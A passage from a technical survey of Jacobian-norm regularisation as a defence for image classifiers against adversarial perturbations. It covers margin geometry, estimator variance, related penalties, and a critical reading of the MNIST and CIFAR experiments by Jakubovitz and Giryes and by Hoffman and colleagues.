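The first-order margin in L-infinity is therefore the gap divided by the L1 norm of $g$, which is the sum of the absolute derivatives, again taking the rival for which this is smallest. In general, for perturbations measured in the $L_p$ norm, the gap is divided by the dual norm of $g$, which is the $L_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Hein and Andriushchenko prove their guarantee in this general form, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the dual norm to adapt DeepFool to other norms. L2 is its own dual, which is why the Frobenius norm suits L2 perturbations.

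Suppose the gap on a digit image is 4 and its gradient has an L2 norm of 2, so the first-order L2 margin is 2.0. If the gradient depends on a single pixel, its L1 norm is also 2 and the L-infinity margin is 2.0 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). If the gradient is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, its L1 norm is 56 and the L-infinity margin is 0.07. Two networks can therefore have the same Frobenius norm and the same L2 margins while one has L-infinity margins 28 times smaller than the other's.

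Hoffman and colleagues remark that minimising the Frobenius norm will also reduce the L1 norm of the Jacobian, because

$$\|J\|_F \leq \sum_{c,i}|J_{c;i}| \leq \sqrt{IC}\,\|J\|_F,$$

where $I$ is the number of inputs and $C$ the number of classes. For the digits, $\sqrt{IC}$ is about 89. A smaller Frobenius norm lowers both limits on the L1 norm, but in the wide range between them the L1 norm can still rise. Replacing a single derivative of 2 with 784 derivatives of 0.05 reduces the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.4 and raises the L1 norm from 2 to 39.

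Jakubovitz and Giryes use the choice of norm to explain a weak result on MNIST against an attack that changes few pixels by large amounts. Changing $n$ pixels by $A$ each gives a perturbation of L2 length $\sqrt{n}|A|$. The attack is designed to minimise only $n$, so a defence aimed at L2 length need not make $n$ large.

### The argument from curvature

Jakubovitz and Giryes also argue that the penalty makes the boundary less positively curved. Earlier work had linked positive curvature to universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that change the labels of many images.

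They start from the boundary between classes 1 and 2, where $z_1 - z_2 = 0$, and express its curvature as $x^\top(H_1 - H_2)x$, with $H_k$ the Hessian of logit $k$. They then replace each Hessian with a product of gradients, $H_k \approx J_k^\top J_k$, where $J_k$ is row $k$ of the Jacobian. This gives

$$x^\top(H_1 - H_2)x \approx (J_1x)^2 - (J_2x)^2 \leq \|J\|_F^2\,\|x\|_2^2,$$

so a smaller Frobenius norm limits how positive the curvature can be.

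The weak point in the argument is replacing the Hessian of a logit with a product of gradients. This approximation is common for the Hessian of a loss, but it can fail for a logit. A linear logit, for example, has a Hessian of zero, whatever its gradient. Doubling a logit also doubles its Hessian but quadruples the product, so the approximation can't be accurate both before and after the doubling.

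For ReLU networks, including the one Jakubovitz and Giryes trained on MNIST, the Hessian of every logit is zero inside each activation region and undefined at the edges. The decision boundary is therefore flat within a region and bends only where it passes into another, because the Jacobian changes abruptly there. The size of the Jacobian at the image does not limit these changes.

Even with accurate Hessians, $x^\top(H_1 - H_2)x$ would not be the curvature of the boundary. That curvature depends on second derivatives in directions along the boundary, divided by the length of the gradient of $z_1 - z_2$. The expression instead uses the direction of the image itself and omits the division. Dividing the logits by ten therefore divides the upper limit by 100, although the boundary keeps the same shape. This derivation gives no reason to expect the penalty to flatten boundaries, though it may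 well do so.

### The direction of the Jacobian

Within an activation region, the logits are $z(x) = J x + b$, where $b$ is a vector of offsets. Suppose for the moment that the offsets are zero, as in a ReLU network without biases, and let $w$ be the difference between the rows of the predicted class and a rival. The logit gap is then $w \cdot x$, and the first-order distance to that rival is

$$\frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

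where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the image. The length of $w$ has cancelled out. In such a network the first-order margin depends on the direction of the Jacobian's rows and not on their size.

Walker and colleagues build their theory on this geometry. They call a classifier "normal-aligned" if, at every training image, each row of the Jacobian is a multiple of that image. Despite the name, the rows need not be perpendicular to any surface on which the data lie. They prove that a normal-aligned classifier minimises the training loss under a fixed limit on the combined size of the Jacobian and the offsets at each image. The proof requires a convex loss and data that are "sparse", meaning that an aligned classifier can change its loss on one training image without affecting its loss on the others.

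With ten classes and the cross-entropy loss, the correct class's row in this solution is $3\gamma x$ and each of the others is $-\gamma x/3$, for some positive $\gamma$. The rows sum to zero, so they lack the shared part that inflated the norm in the earlier example. Even so, Jakubovitz and Giryes' lower bound is only 75% of the first-order margin if the nine rival logits are equal.

Walker and colleagues also prove that this solution has the widest first-order margin within a certain class of models. The class excludes constant functions by requiring the difference between two offsets, divided by the length of $w$, to be at most $\lambda$. The margin then can't exceed $\|x\|_2 + \lambda$. When the offsets are zero, this limit is the distance from the image to an all-black one, where all the logits are equal.

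The penalty could widen margins by removing the part of $w$ at right angles to the image, which explains the effect better than a reduction in the size of $w$ alone. That part contributes nothing to the logits at that image, so removing it does not change the classification loss there, but it does lower the penalty. For example, let $x = (0, 2)$ and $w = (1.5, 2)$. The logit gap $w \cdot x$ is 4, the length of $w$ is 2.5, and the first-order margin is 1.6. Setting the first component of $w$ to zero leaves the gap at 4 and raises the margin to 2.0. Halving $w$ instead would reduce its length by more, but it would also halve the gap and leave the margin at 1.6.

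In Jakubovitz and Giryes' MNIST results, the average DeepFool perturbation rose from 21% to 34% of the image's length. On this scale, full alignment without offsets would correspond to 100%. The comparison is rough because DeepFool follows the real boundary rather than its linear approximation at the image.

Alignment alone does not guarantee a wide margin. Walker and colleagues construct an aligned network in which each hidden unit responds to only one training image. If the images have length 1 and the most similar pair has an inner product of 0.9, moving either image of that pair a twentieth of the way to black switches off its unit, and all the logits tie. The rows point in the right direction, but the offsets reduce the margin. The theorem on robustness also concerns the linear approximation at the image, so it has the same limitation as the first-order margin.

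*DeepDefense* (2025) proposes a related penalty, which aligns the gradient of the loss with the input. It claims robustness to perturbations perpendicular to the input, arguing that parallel ones mostly strengthen or weaken features that are already present. To first order, an aligned gradient makes perpendicular perturbations harmless. But an attacker can choose any direction, and against an aligned classifier the shortest perturbation that works is parallel to the image and dims it. A test restricted to perpendicular perturbations would miss this perturbation.

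Walker and colleagues' direct evidence that alignment improves robustness comes mainly from kernel models on tabular data rather than neural networks on images. They changed the starting point of an existing method to favour alignment. Average alignment, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and the share of correctly classified examples that PGD could flip fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%. The change in robustness was statistically significant but small. In a separate comparison on MNIST, the ordinary Jacobian penalty produced more alignment and robustness than a penalty on only the part of the Jacobian at right angles to the image, even though the theory identifies that part as the harmful one.

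## How the Jacobian penalty is computed, and related penalties

Hoffman and colleagues add the penalty to the loss that training already minimises. For a batch $B$ of training images, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bare}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

The bare loss is the average cross-entropy over the batch plus any other regularisers, such as weight decay. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The digit experiments used $\lambda = 0.01$, chosen for its results on clean images and under random noise. The CIFAR-10 experiments used the same value without further tuning, and the ImageNet experiments tested values from 0.0001 to 0.001.

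### The exact computation

Neural network software computes derivatives by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from a single number. One backward pass from the logit $z_c$ to the pixels gives row $c$ of the Jacobian. The exact penalty is the sum of the rows' squared lengths, so it takes one pass per class, or ten for the digits and a thousand for ImageNet. The program must then differentiate the penalty with respect to the network's weights to learn how to change them.

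ReLU networks complicate this last step. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, note that the Jacobian of such a network does not change with the biases except where a unit switches on or off. The penalty therefore contributes nothing to the gradient for the biases, and its value jumps when a change in the weights switches a unit. They saw no training problems they could attribute to these jumps. For the same reason, the gradient of the penalty does not reflect how close an image is to the edge of its activation region, beyond which the slopes may be much steeper. Hoffman and colleagues' digit network uses the smooth tanh function, but their CIFAR-10 networks use ReLU.

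### One random direction instead of every class

Hoffman and colleagues avoid the cost of one pass per class by estimating the norm from a random combination of the logits. For each image, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw $C$ numbers from a standard normal distribution, where $C$ is the number of classes, and divide them by their overall length. This gives a random unit vector $\hat v$ in the output space.
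2. Multiply each logit by the matching entry of $\hat v$ and add up the results to get the single number $\hat v \cdot z$.
3. Run one backward pass to differentiate this number with respect to the pixels, which gives $\hat v^\top J$.
4. Square the length of that vector and multiply by $C$.
5. Average over the batch, and over the draws if there is more than one per image.
6. Backpropagate again to get the gradient of this average with respect to the weights.

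The estimate is right on average because the square of each entry of $\hat v$ averages $1/C$, while the product of two different entries averages zero. Hence

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat v^\top J\|_2^2\right].$$

A Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has squared norm 25. The estimate is $2 \times 9 = 18$ when $\hat v$ points along the first logit and $2 \times 16 = 32$ when it points along the second. Other directions give values in between, and the average over all directions is 25.

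Equation 8 in the paper, which gives the estimate for a finite number of draws, omits the factor $C$ that Algorithm 1 includes. Implementing the equation as printed makes the penalty ten times too weak on the digits and a thousand times too weak on ImageNet.

One backward pass is enough for the whole batch. The program sums $\hat v \cdot z$ over the images, each with its own random vector, and differentiates the sum. This works because each image's logits depend only on its own pixels. Batch normalisation breaks this condition during training because it rescales each image's activations using statistics of the whole batch, so the result only approximates the penalty in the formula.

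### How noisy the estimate is

For one draw, Hoffman and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate and show that, relative to the square of its mean, it is at most

$$\frac{2(C-1)}{C+2}.$$

With ten classes this is 1.5, so the relative standard deviation is at most about 1.22. One draw for one image can be off by more than the quantity it estimates. Over a batch of 100 independent draws for images with similar Jacobian norms, the relative standard deviation falls to about 0.12, but it falls by less if a few images with very large Jacobians dominate the sum.

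The worst case occurs when all the rows of the Jacobian are multiples of one vector. At the other extreme, if the rows are perpendicular and equally long, every direction gives exactly the right answer. Trained networks can be far from the worst case. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, report that the Jacobian had a stable rank of about 32 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. With a stable rank of 32, Hoffman and colleagues' variance formula gives a relative standard deviation of at most about 0.2 for a single draw. This supports their speculation that datasets with many classes might have less variance than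 their bound allows.

The estimate is unbiased, so its errors also average out over many training steps. Hoffman and colleagues trained on the digits in batches of 100, with five runs each for one draw per image, three draws per image and the exact computation. The differences in test accuracy and final Jacobian norm were negligible.

Random vectors other than unit vectors can also be used. Varga and colleagues prove that any random vector with uncorrelated entries of mean square one gives an unbiased estimate. Another option is to pick one class at random and use only its row of the Jacobian. With ten classes, the relative variance of this estimate can reach 9 when one row is much longer than the rest. In Varga and colleagues' experiments, this method improved accuracy less than random directions did.

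### Cost and timing

Training the digit network with one draw per image took about 1.3 times as long as training it without the penalty. The largest increase Hoffman and colleagues observed was a factor of about two, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also derive a formula, for fully connected networks, that gives the gradient of the exact penalty without random draws, but their main algorithm uses random directions.

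Hoffman and colleagues apply the penalty throughout training. Jakubovitz and Giryes first train the network without it until test accuracy is high, then add it in a second phase. This takes less computation and also works on a network that someone else has already trained. Because the second phase is extra training, a fair comparison would train the undefended network for just as long.

The two penalties also differ in form, because Jakubovitz and Giryes take the square root of the summed squares and so penalise the norm rather than its square. The slope of the squared penalty is proportional to the norm, so its effect weakens as the norm shrinks. The unsquared penalty has a constant slope, so it has a stronger effect on small norms. The coefficients in the two papers are therefore not comparable. Estimation with random directions also suits the squared form better, because the square root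 of an unbiased estimate is too low on average.

### Earlier versions

Penalties on input derivatives are much older than the interest in adversarial examples. In 1991, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed improving accuracy on new data with "double backpropagation", which penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They had to derive the gradients by hand, and slow hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers.

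In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed penalising the full input-output Jacobian as a defence against attacks. They thought this would require too much computation, so they penalised each layer's Jacobian separately. According to Hoffman and colleagues, later authors found that this layer-wise version reduced clean accuracy and improved robustness only marginally.

In 2017, Jure Sokolić and colleagues implemented the full penalty with one backward pass per class, again to improve accuracy on new data. They differentiated the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. When a prediction is confident, with one probability close to 1, the probabilities barely change with the logits, so their derivatives with respect to the pixels are close to zero even if the logits change steeply. Varga and colleagues compared the two and found that logits worked better on their tasks.

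Varga and colleagues also introduced the random-direction method, as Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge. They called it "spectral regularisation", although it estimates the Frobenius norm. They used it to improve accuracy when training data are scarce and did not test it against attacks. Hoffman and colleagues added the variance analysis, the comparison with the exact penalty, and the tests with noise and attacks.

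Varga and colleagues anticipated the objection that a network could have small derivatives at the training images and large ones everywhere else. They report experiments on real and synthetic tasks in which ordinary training did not find such solutions and the penalised networks generalised well. These results offer some reassurance about typical new images but are weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for the unusual inputs where the derivatives are still large.

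### Related penalties

Several other penalties combine the same derivatives differently. The table gives each penalty's formula for one image, where $p$ is the vector of softmax probabilities and $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 for the correct class $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The last two columns apply the formulas to the two linear classifiers from the discussion of the first-order margin. Both classifiers have a logit gap of 4 and a margin of 2.0, but they differ in the part of the Jacobian that the two logits share.

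| Penalty | Formula | Rows (0, 1), (0, −1) | Rows (10, 1), (10, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | $\sum_c \lVert \nabla z_c \rVert_2^2$ | 2 | 202 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | $\sum_{j,k} \lVert \nabla z_j - \nabla z_k \rVert_2^2$ | 8 | 8 |
| Input-gradient | $\lVert J^\top (p - e_y) \rVert_2^2$ | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Layer-wise (DREG) | $\frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \phi'(a_i^{(\ell)})^2 \lVert W_i^{(\ell)} \rVert_2^2$ | 2 | 202 |
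| Two-to-infinity | $\max_i \sum_c J_{c;i}^2$ | 2 | 200 |

**Cross-Lipschitz.** This penalty, from Hein and Andriushchenko, uses the differences between rows that determine the first-order margin. It is therefore the same for both classifiers. Jakubovitz and Giryes object that it requires $C(C-1)/2$ terms, compared with $C$ for the Jacobian penalty. But if $\bar g$ is the average of the rows, then

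$$\sum_{j,k} \|\nabla z_j - \nabla z_k\|_2^2 = 2C \sum_c \|\nabla z_c - \bar g\|_2^2,$$

so $C$ gradients are enough. The random-direction method works here as well. Subtracting the average of the entries from the random vector before scaling it to length one removes the shared part of the Jacobian, and the factor $C$ in step 4 becomes $C - 1$. This estimates the sum on the right, without the factor $2C$, from a single backward pass. So the cross-Lipschitz penalty need not cost more than the Jacobian penalty, and it follows the geometry of the boundary more closely.

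Drucker and LeCun's input-gradient penalty needs only one backward pass, because the loss is a single number. Varga and colleagues show that, with cross-entropy, it amounts to projecting the Jacobian onto $p - e_y$. The entries of this vector sum to zero, so any gradient component shared by all the logits cancels here too. But the vector also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct class. Multiplying all the logits of either classifier by ten leaves the margin at 2.0 and makes the Jacobian penalty a hundred times larger, but reduces the input-gradient penalty from 0.0013 to less than $10^{-32}$. A network can therefore reduce the input-gradient penalty by becoming overconfident, which risks gradient masking.

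Martnishn (2026) revives the layer-wise approach in *DREG*. In the formula, $L$ is the number of layers, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the input to unit $i$ of layer $\ell$, $\phi'$ is the derivative of the activation function, and $W_i^{(\ell)}$ contains the unit's incoming weights. For a ReLU unit, $\phi'$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so the penalty is weight decay restricted to the active units. Computing it requires only the forward pass, with no backward pass to the pixels.

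The layer-wise penalty, however, is less closely tied to the network's overall response than a penalty on the input-output Jacobian. Suppose one layer copies the input into two units and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The input-output Jacobian is zero, yet both layers incur a penalty. If the average includes the output layer, a layer-wise penalty of $R$ also guarantees only that the squared Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian is at most $R^L$ for $L$ layers, which is a million for three layers and $R = 100$. Martnishn tested the penalty on clean and artificially corrupted data and warns against extending the results to adversarial attacks without further validation.

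The **two-to-infinity** penalty of Tsyganov and colleagues applies only to the logits' response to the pixel that affects them most. They write the Jacobian with one row per pixel, so the "largest row" in their definition is the largest column in the notation used here. Finding that pixel with certainty would require the whole matrix. Their algorithm instead estimates the response to every pixel from products of the Jacobian with random vectors of 1s and −1s, picks the pixel with the highest estimate, and computes the response to that pixel exactly.

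Tsyganov and colleagues allow five such products per training step, compared with one for Hoffman and colleagues' method. On synthetic matrices of 5,000 rows with one row slightly longer than the rest, the algorithm needed about 400 products to be consistently accurate. With five, it will often pick a pixel other than the most influential one, which makes the penalty too low. They also found that applying the penalty only once every 50 steps still improved accuracy by up to one percentage point, while adding almost no time.

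### Training on noisy images

Adding random noise to the training images has nearly the same effect as a Jacobian penalty if the loss is the squared error. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output, $t$ the target, and $\epsilon$ normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. Expanding $f(x + \epsilon)$ to second order and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\epsilon) - t\|_2^2 \approx \|f(x) - t\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_c (f_c - t_c)\,\text{tr}\,H_c,$$

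where $\text{tr}\,H_c$ is the sum of the second derivatives of output $c$ with respect to each pixel. The terms linear in the noise disappear because the noise averages to zero. The middle term is the Jacobian penalty, which arises because $\|J\epsilon\|_2^2$ has an average of $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$.

The last term has no lower bound, so minimising the expression directly could fail badly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, shows that for training, the extra terms reduce to a form that contains only first derivatives and is never negative. This is because a network with the lowest squared error outputs the average target for each input, apart from a correction of order $\sigma^2$. The errors $f_c - t_c$ then cancel on average, leaving a last term of order $\sigma^4$.

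The approximation is exact for a linear network, but for other networks the noise must be small enough for the expansion to hold over the full length of the noise vector. With squared error, Hoffman and colleagues' coefficient of 0.01 would correspond to $\sigma = 0.07$ per pixel, on the scale of the network's input images. With 784 pixels, such noise has a length of about 2.

Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, and then the equivalence is looser. The same expansion gives, in place of the Jacobian penalty,

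$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_c p_c\, \Big\|\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Big\|_2^2,$$

along with a term in the second derivatives of the logits. This expression leaves out the shared part of the Jacobian and fades as the network becomes confident, so it behaves more like the input-gradient penalty. Training with noise also has an advantage over any penalty at the images themselves. The noisy copies lie some distance away, so training responds to steep slopes there as well.

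### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

Adversarial training has a similar connection to the Jacobian, but through the worst perturbation instead of the average one. Its measure is the operator norm

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q,$$

the largest change in the logits, measured in the $L_q$ norm, that a perturbation of $L_p$ size 1 can cause in the linearised network. With $p = q = 2$ this is the spectral norm. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to penalising this norm at the training images under four conditions:

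- The network is piecewise linear, and the attack's limit $\varepsilon$ is so small that all permitted perturbations stay within one activation region.
- The attack maximises the $L_q$ distance between the logits of the clean and the perturbed image.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so each new perturbation depends only on the latest gradient.
- Both $p$ and $q$ are 1, 2 or infinity.

Under the first two conditions, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by exactly $J\delta$, and the largest possible size of this change is $\varepsilon\|J\|_{p,q}$. The infinite step size makes the two algorithms match as well, because PGD then multiplies alternately by the Jacobian and its transpose. This is the power method, a standard way of finding a matrix's largest singular value. Both algorithms therefore need the same amount of computation, which grows with the number of iterations.

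The first condition fails for attacks of realistic size because they cross many activation regions, but Roth and colleagues argue that an approximately constant Jacobian is enough. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained adversarially or with a spectral-norm penalty stayed close to their linear approximation up to the perturbation size used in training, while the ordinary network did not. The equivalence therefore holds more closely at the end of such training than at the beginning. Both methods also enlarged the activation regions around the data, but not far from it, judging by how many units kept their state under random noise.

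The second condition excludes the usual form of adversarial training, which maximises the cross-entropy loss. For the classifier with rows (10, 1) and (10, −1), the perturbation that changes the logits most is along the first input. It raises or lowers both logits equally, so it never changes the label. An attack on the logit distance would choose this harmless direction, while an attack on the cross-entropy would move along the second input, which can change the label.

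Tsyganov and colleagues also use the theorem to motivate the two-to-infinity penalty. For pixel perturbations, their norm is $\|J\|_{1,2}$, so the corresponding attack limits the L1 norm of the perturbation. They tested the penalty against FGSM and PGD in the usual L-infinity setting, with a limit of 2/255. The equivalence does not apply in that setting.

Unlike these operator norms, the Frobenius norm describes the average response to random noise. It is also an upper bound on the spectral norm. Roth and colleagues therefore expect the Jacobian penalty to protect less well than a spectral-norm penalty against iterative L2 attacks. (The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, not the sum of the singular values, as they describe it.) At the same coefficient, the squared Frobenius norm penalises the largest singular value as strongly as the squared spectral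 norm does. It also penalises all the others, which may reduce accuracy without hindering the worst perturbation. In the CIFAR-100 network with a stable rank of 32, the square of the largest singular value made up only about 3% of the squared Frobenius norm.

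## The first tests against noise and attacks

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) and Hoffman and colleagues (2019) provided early experimental evidence for the Jacobian penalty. Both studies appeared before AutoAttack became a common test, so each group chose its own attacks and its own version of adversarial training as a baseline.

### Longer perturbations under DeepFool

Jakubovitz and Giryes used convolutional networks with ReLU units. Their MNIST network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and it classifies 99.08% of the test digits correctly without a defence. A larger network, with eight convolutional layers, reaches 88.79% on CIFAR-10 and 59.64% on CIFAR-100. After ordinary training, they trained the networks further with the penalty, whose coefficient was 0.1 for MNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR-100.

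Their main measure is the L2 length of the perturbation DeepFool finds divided by the L2 length of the image, averaged over the images. The table gives it as a percentage.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 1.21% | 0.61% |
| Adversarial training | 22.4% | 1.23% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 23.4% | 1.43% | 0.76% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.0% | 2.08% | not run |
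| Jacobian penalty | 34.2% | 3.42% | 1.55% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 36.3% | 6.03% | 3.34% |

The penalty made the average perturbation 1.7 times as long on MNIST and 2.8 times as long on CIFAR-10. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9 when pixels run from 0 to 1, so the average perturbation there grew from roughly 1.9 to 3.1. Combining the penalty with adversarial training made the average perturbation on CIFAR-10 five times as long as it was for the undefended network.

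The penalty reduced clean accuracy only slightly, if at all. On CIFAR-10, Jakubovitz and Giryes report 89.16% with the penalty, slightly more than without it. On MNIST, accuracy fell to 98.44%, so the error rate rose by about 70%, from 0.92% to 1.56%.

The MNIST comparison slightly favours the Jacobian penalty, because its figure comes from applying the penalty in a second phase of training, while the figures for the two rival penalties come from applying them throughout. A separate table in the paper gives results for both schedules. With a second phase, the cross-Lipschitz penalty reaches 30.0% and the input-gradient penalty 24.0%, so the ranking stays the same.

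On MNIST, Jacobian regularisation reduced the Jacobian's average norm at the original images from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but lengthened the perturbations by a factor of only 1.7. Most of the reduction in the norm therefore did not make the perturbations longer. Some of it may instead reflect smaller gaps between the logits, as the earlier argument about rescaling suggests. Adversarial training left the norm almost unchanged, at 0.141, and still lengthened the perturbations slightly.

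Increasing the penalty's coefficient also stopped helping after a point. On MNIST, the average perturbation grew from 22.2% of the image's length at a coefficient of 0.001 to 34.2% at 0.1, then fell to 33.5% at 1, where accuracy was down to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 4.83% with a coefficient of 2, where accuracy was 86.3%. The coefficient that Jakubovitz and Giryes chose for MNIST scored best of the ten they list on the same DeepFool measure they then use to compare the defences, but they show no such search for the rival penalties.

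DeepFool can also step past the nearest boundary, which matters for this defence in particular. Suppose the gap between two logits is 4 and its slope at the image is 1, so the first step has length 4. If the slope gets much steeper nearby, the gap may close after a distance of only 0.5. If the step then lands on another label, the recorded perturbation is eight times too long, because the standard algorithm does not search back along the line for the crossing. A penalty that flattened the logits only right around the images could therefore lengthen DeepFool's perturbations without moving any boundary.

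### One step, or one pixel at a time

Jakubovitz and Giryes also plotted accuracy against FGSM step size. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network with the Jacobian penalty stayed more accurate than those with adversarial training or either rival penalty, and combining the penalty with adversarial training improved accuracy further. This is modest evidence about margins, because FGSM relies on the gradient at the image itself, which is where the penalty acts.

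The third attack was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly picks the pixel with the most influence towards a target class and changes it. It ran for up to 80 rounds on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. The Jacobian penalty did better than the other three defences on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it did better than the cross-Lipschitz penalty but worse than the input-gradient penalty.

They attribute the MNIST result to the mismatch of norms described earlier, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same mismatch exists on CIFAR-10, where the penalty ranked first. The best layer to penalise also depended on the attack. On MNIST, penalising the layer before the logits worked better against JSMA but worse against FGSM and DeepFool.

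### A smaller norm and some pictures

Hoffman and colleagues trained with the penalty from the start. They compared it with two standard regularisers, L2 (weight decay) and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table gives the average Jacobian norm on the test set and the clean accuracy for their LeNet on MNIST and a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

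| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| L2 | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty makes the derivatives small on new images as well as on the training set. It did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 percentage points, a loss that the other two regularisers more than made up for.

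Hoffman and colleagues conclude from the smaller norm that the margins have grown. As explained earlier, a smaller norm does not prove this, and their own results include a partial counterexample. L2 regularisation cut the norm on MNIST to a seventh, yet they say it does not necessarily make the decision regions larger. If the regions can stay about the same size after a sevenfold reduction, separate evidence is needed to show that a thirtyfold reduction has enlarged them.

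They also tested the MNIST networks on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, which is a natural change in the data rather than noise or an attack. Accuracy rose from 80.4% without regularisation to 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9% with dropout and 83.3% with L2. The penalty gave the smallest Jacobian norm of the three methods but also the smallest gain in accuracy, although the uncertainties for the penalty and dropout overlap.

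Their evidence about the decision regions is a set of pictures. For each picture, they chose a test digit and a random plane through it in the 784-dimensional input space, coloured the plane by predicted class, and drew a circle to mark the nearest boundary within the plane. Without regularisation, the regions look ragged. L2 regularisation smooths them, and the Jacobian penalty makes the region around the digit visibly larger. An appendix repeats this with other digits and training runs.

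The circles are much larger than the true margins, as they are in any random slice, and a few circles are weak evidence for comparing networks. Hoffman and colleagues could easily have averaged the radius over a few thousand digits and planes, but they do not report doing so.

A second set of pictures shows planes that each pass through a test digit and two FGSM adversarial examples, one made against an undefended network and one against a defended network. The example made against the undefended network does not fool the defended one. This is limited evidence of robustness, because a real attacker would compute the perturbation against the network under attack. The defended network was trained with both the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training, so the pictures can't show the effect of the penalty alone.

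### Accuracy under noise

On MNIST, the network with the Jacobian penalty stayed more accurate as noise increased than those with L2 regularisation, dropout or neither. Hoffman and colleagues say this "quantitatively validates" the larger decision regions in their pictures.

The noise results support the claim of larger regions in one sense. When a network classifies 99% of clean digits correctly, its accuracy under noise is close to the average share of noisy copies that keep the clean digit's label. Higher accuracy under noise therefore means that, on average, more of a digit's typical surroundings have the right label. The paper doesn't measure the volume of any region, and estimating the margin from the noise curves requires an assumption about the shape of the boundaries.

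The choice of coefficient also weakens the MNIST result. Hoffman and colleagues tuned it partly on this kind of noise, but took the strengths of L2 regularisation and dropout from reference implementations, so some of the penalty's lead may come from tuning. This objection doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where they reused the coefficient and the penalty still helped under noise, both on the network in the table and on a ResNet-18.

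One further experiment measures decision-region size directly. It perturbs each of 1,000 test images by increasing amounts in a random direction until the network makes a mistake, which gives the distance to an error in that direction. The experiment covers only undefended networks and networks with both the penalty and adversarial training, so a difference between the two could come from either defence.

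### Accuracy under attack

In the same experiment, CW needed the shortest perturbations to fool all three networks, with and without the defences, followed by PGD, FGSM and random noise. Hoffman and colleagues warn that FGSM and PGD can misrepresent where the nearest boundary is. This warning applies to their own adversarial slices, which rely on FGSM.

On MNIST, the penalty gave better accuracy than adversarial training under both PGD and CW, and combining the two gave better accuracy still. Every network in this comparison also had L2 regularisation and dropout. Increasing the penalty's coefficient generally made the networks more robust but reduced clean accuracy by varying amounts. The distance needed to fool a network could typically double before clean accuracy fell noticeably, a gain similar to those Jakubovitz and Giryes found with DeepFool.

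On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped against CW, but the PGD results were mixed. When combined with adversarial training, the penalty did not consistently help at perturbation sizes where accuracy had already fallen a lot. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this may be an artefact, because PGD overestimates the distance to the boundary and the penalty may simplify the loss surface that PGD searches. If so, PGD would come closer to the true distance on a penalised network than on an unpenalised one, making the penalty look less effective than it is.

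That is possible, but the case for the penalty on CIFAR-10 would then depend on CW, which failed to fool the ResNet-18 on some images at any distance. CW has no limit on the size of the perturbation, and many valid images belong to other classes according to the network, so in these cases the search missed adversarial images that exist. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that they had not carefully tuned the attack. The CW curves for the ResNet-18 must therefore overstate robustness, and the amount could differ between the networks with and without the penalty.

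They knew that a badly chosen attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. They also tried defensive distillation with a softmax temperature of 100. The network seemed robust to FGSM and PGD when they attacked it at a temperature of 1, but attacking it at 100 showed that it was fragile. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) cites earlier advice to test a defence with several attacks, including ones designed to defeat it. Neither of the two studies describes an attack designed against the Jacobian penalty.

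### Weak baselines

Both studies report that the Jacobian penalty beats adversarial training, but the adversarial training in both was weak.

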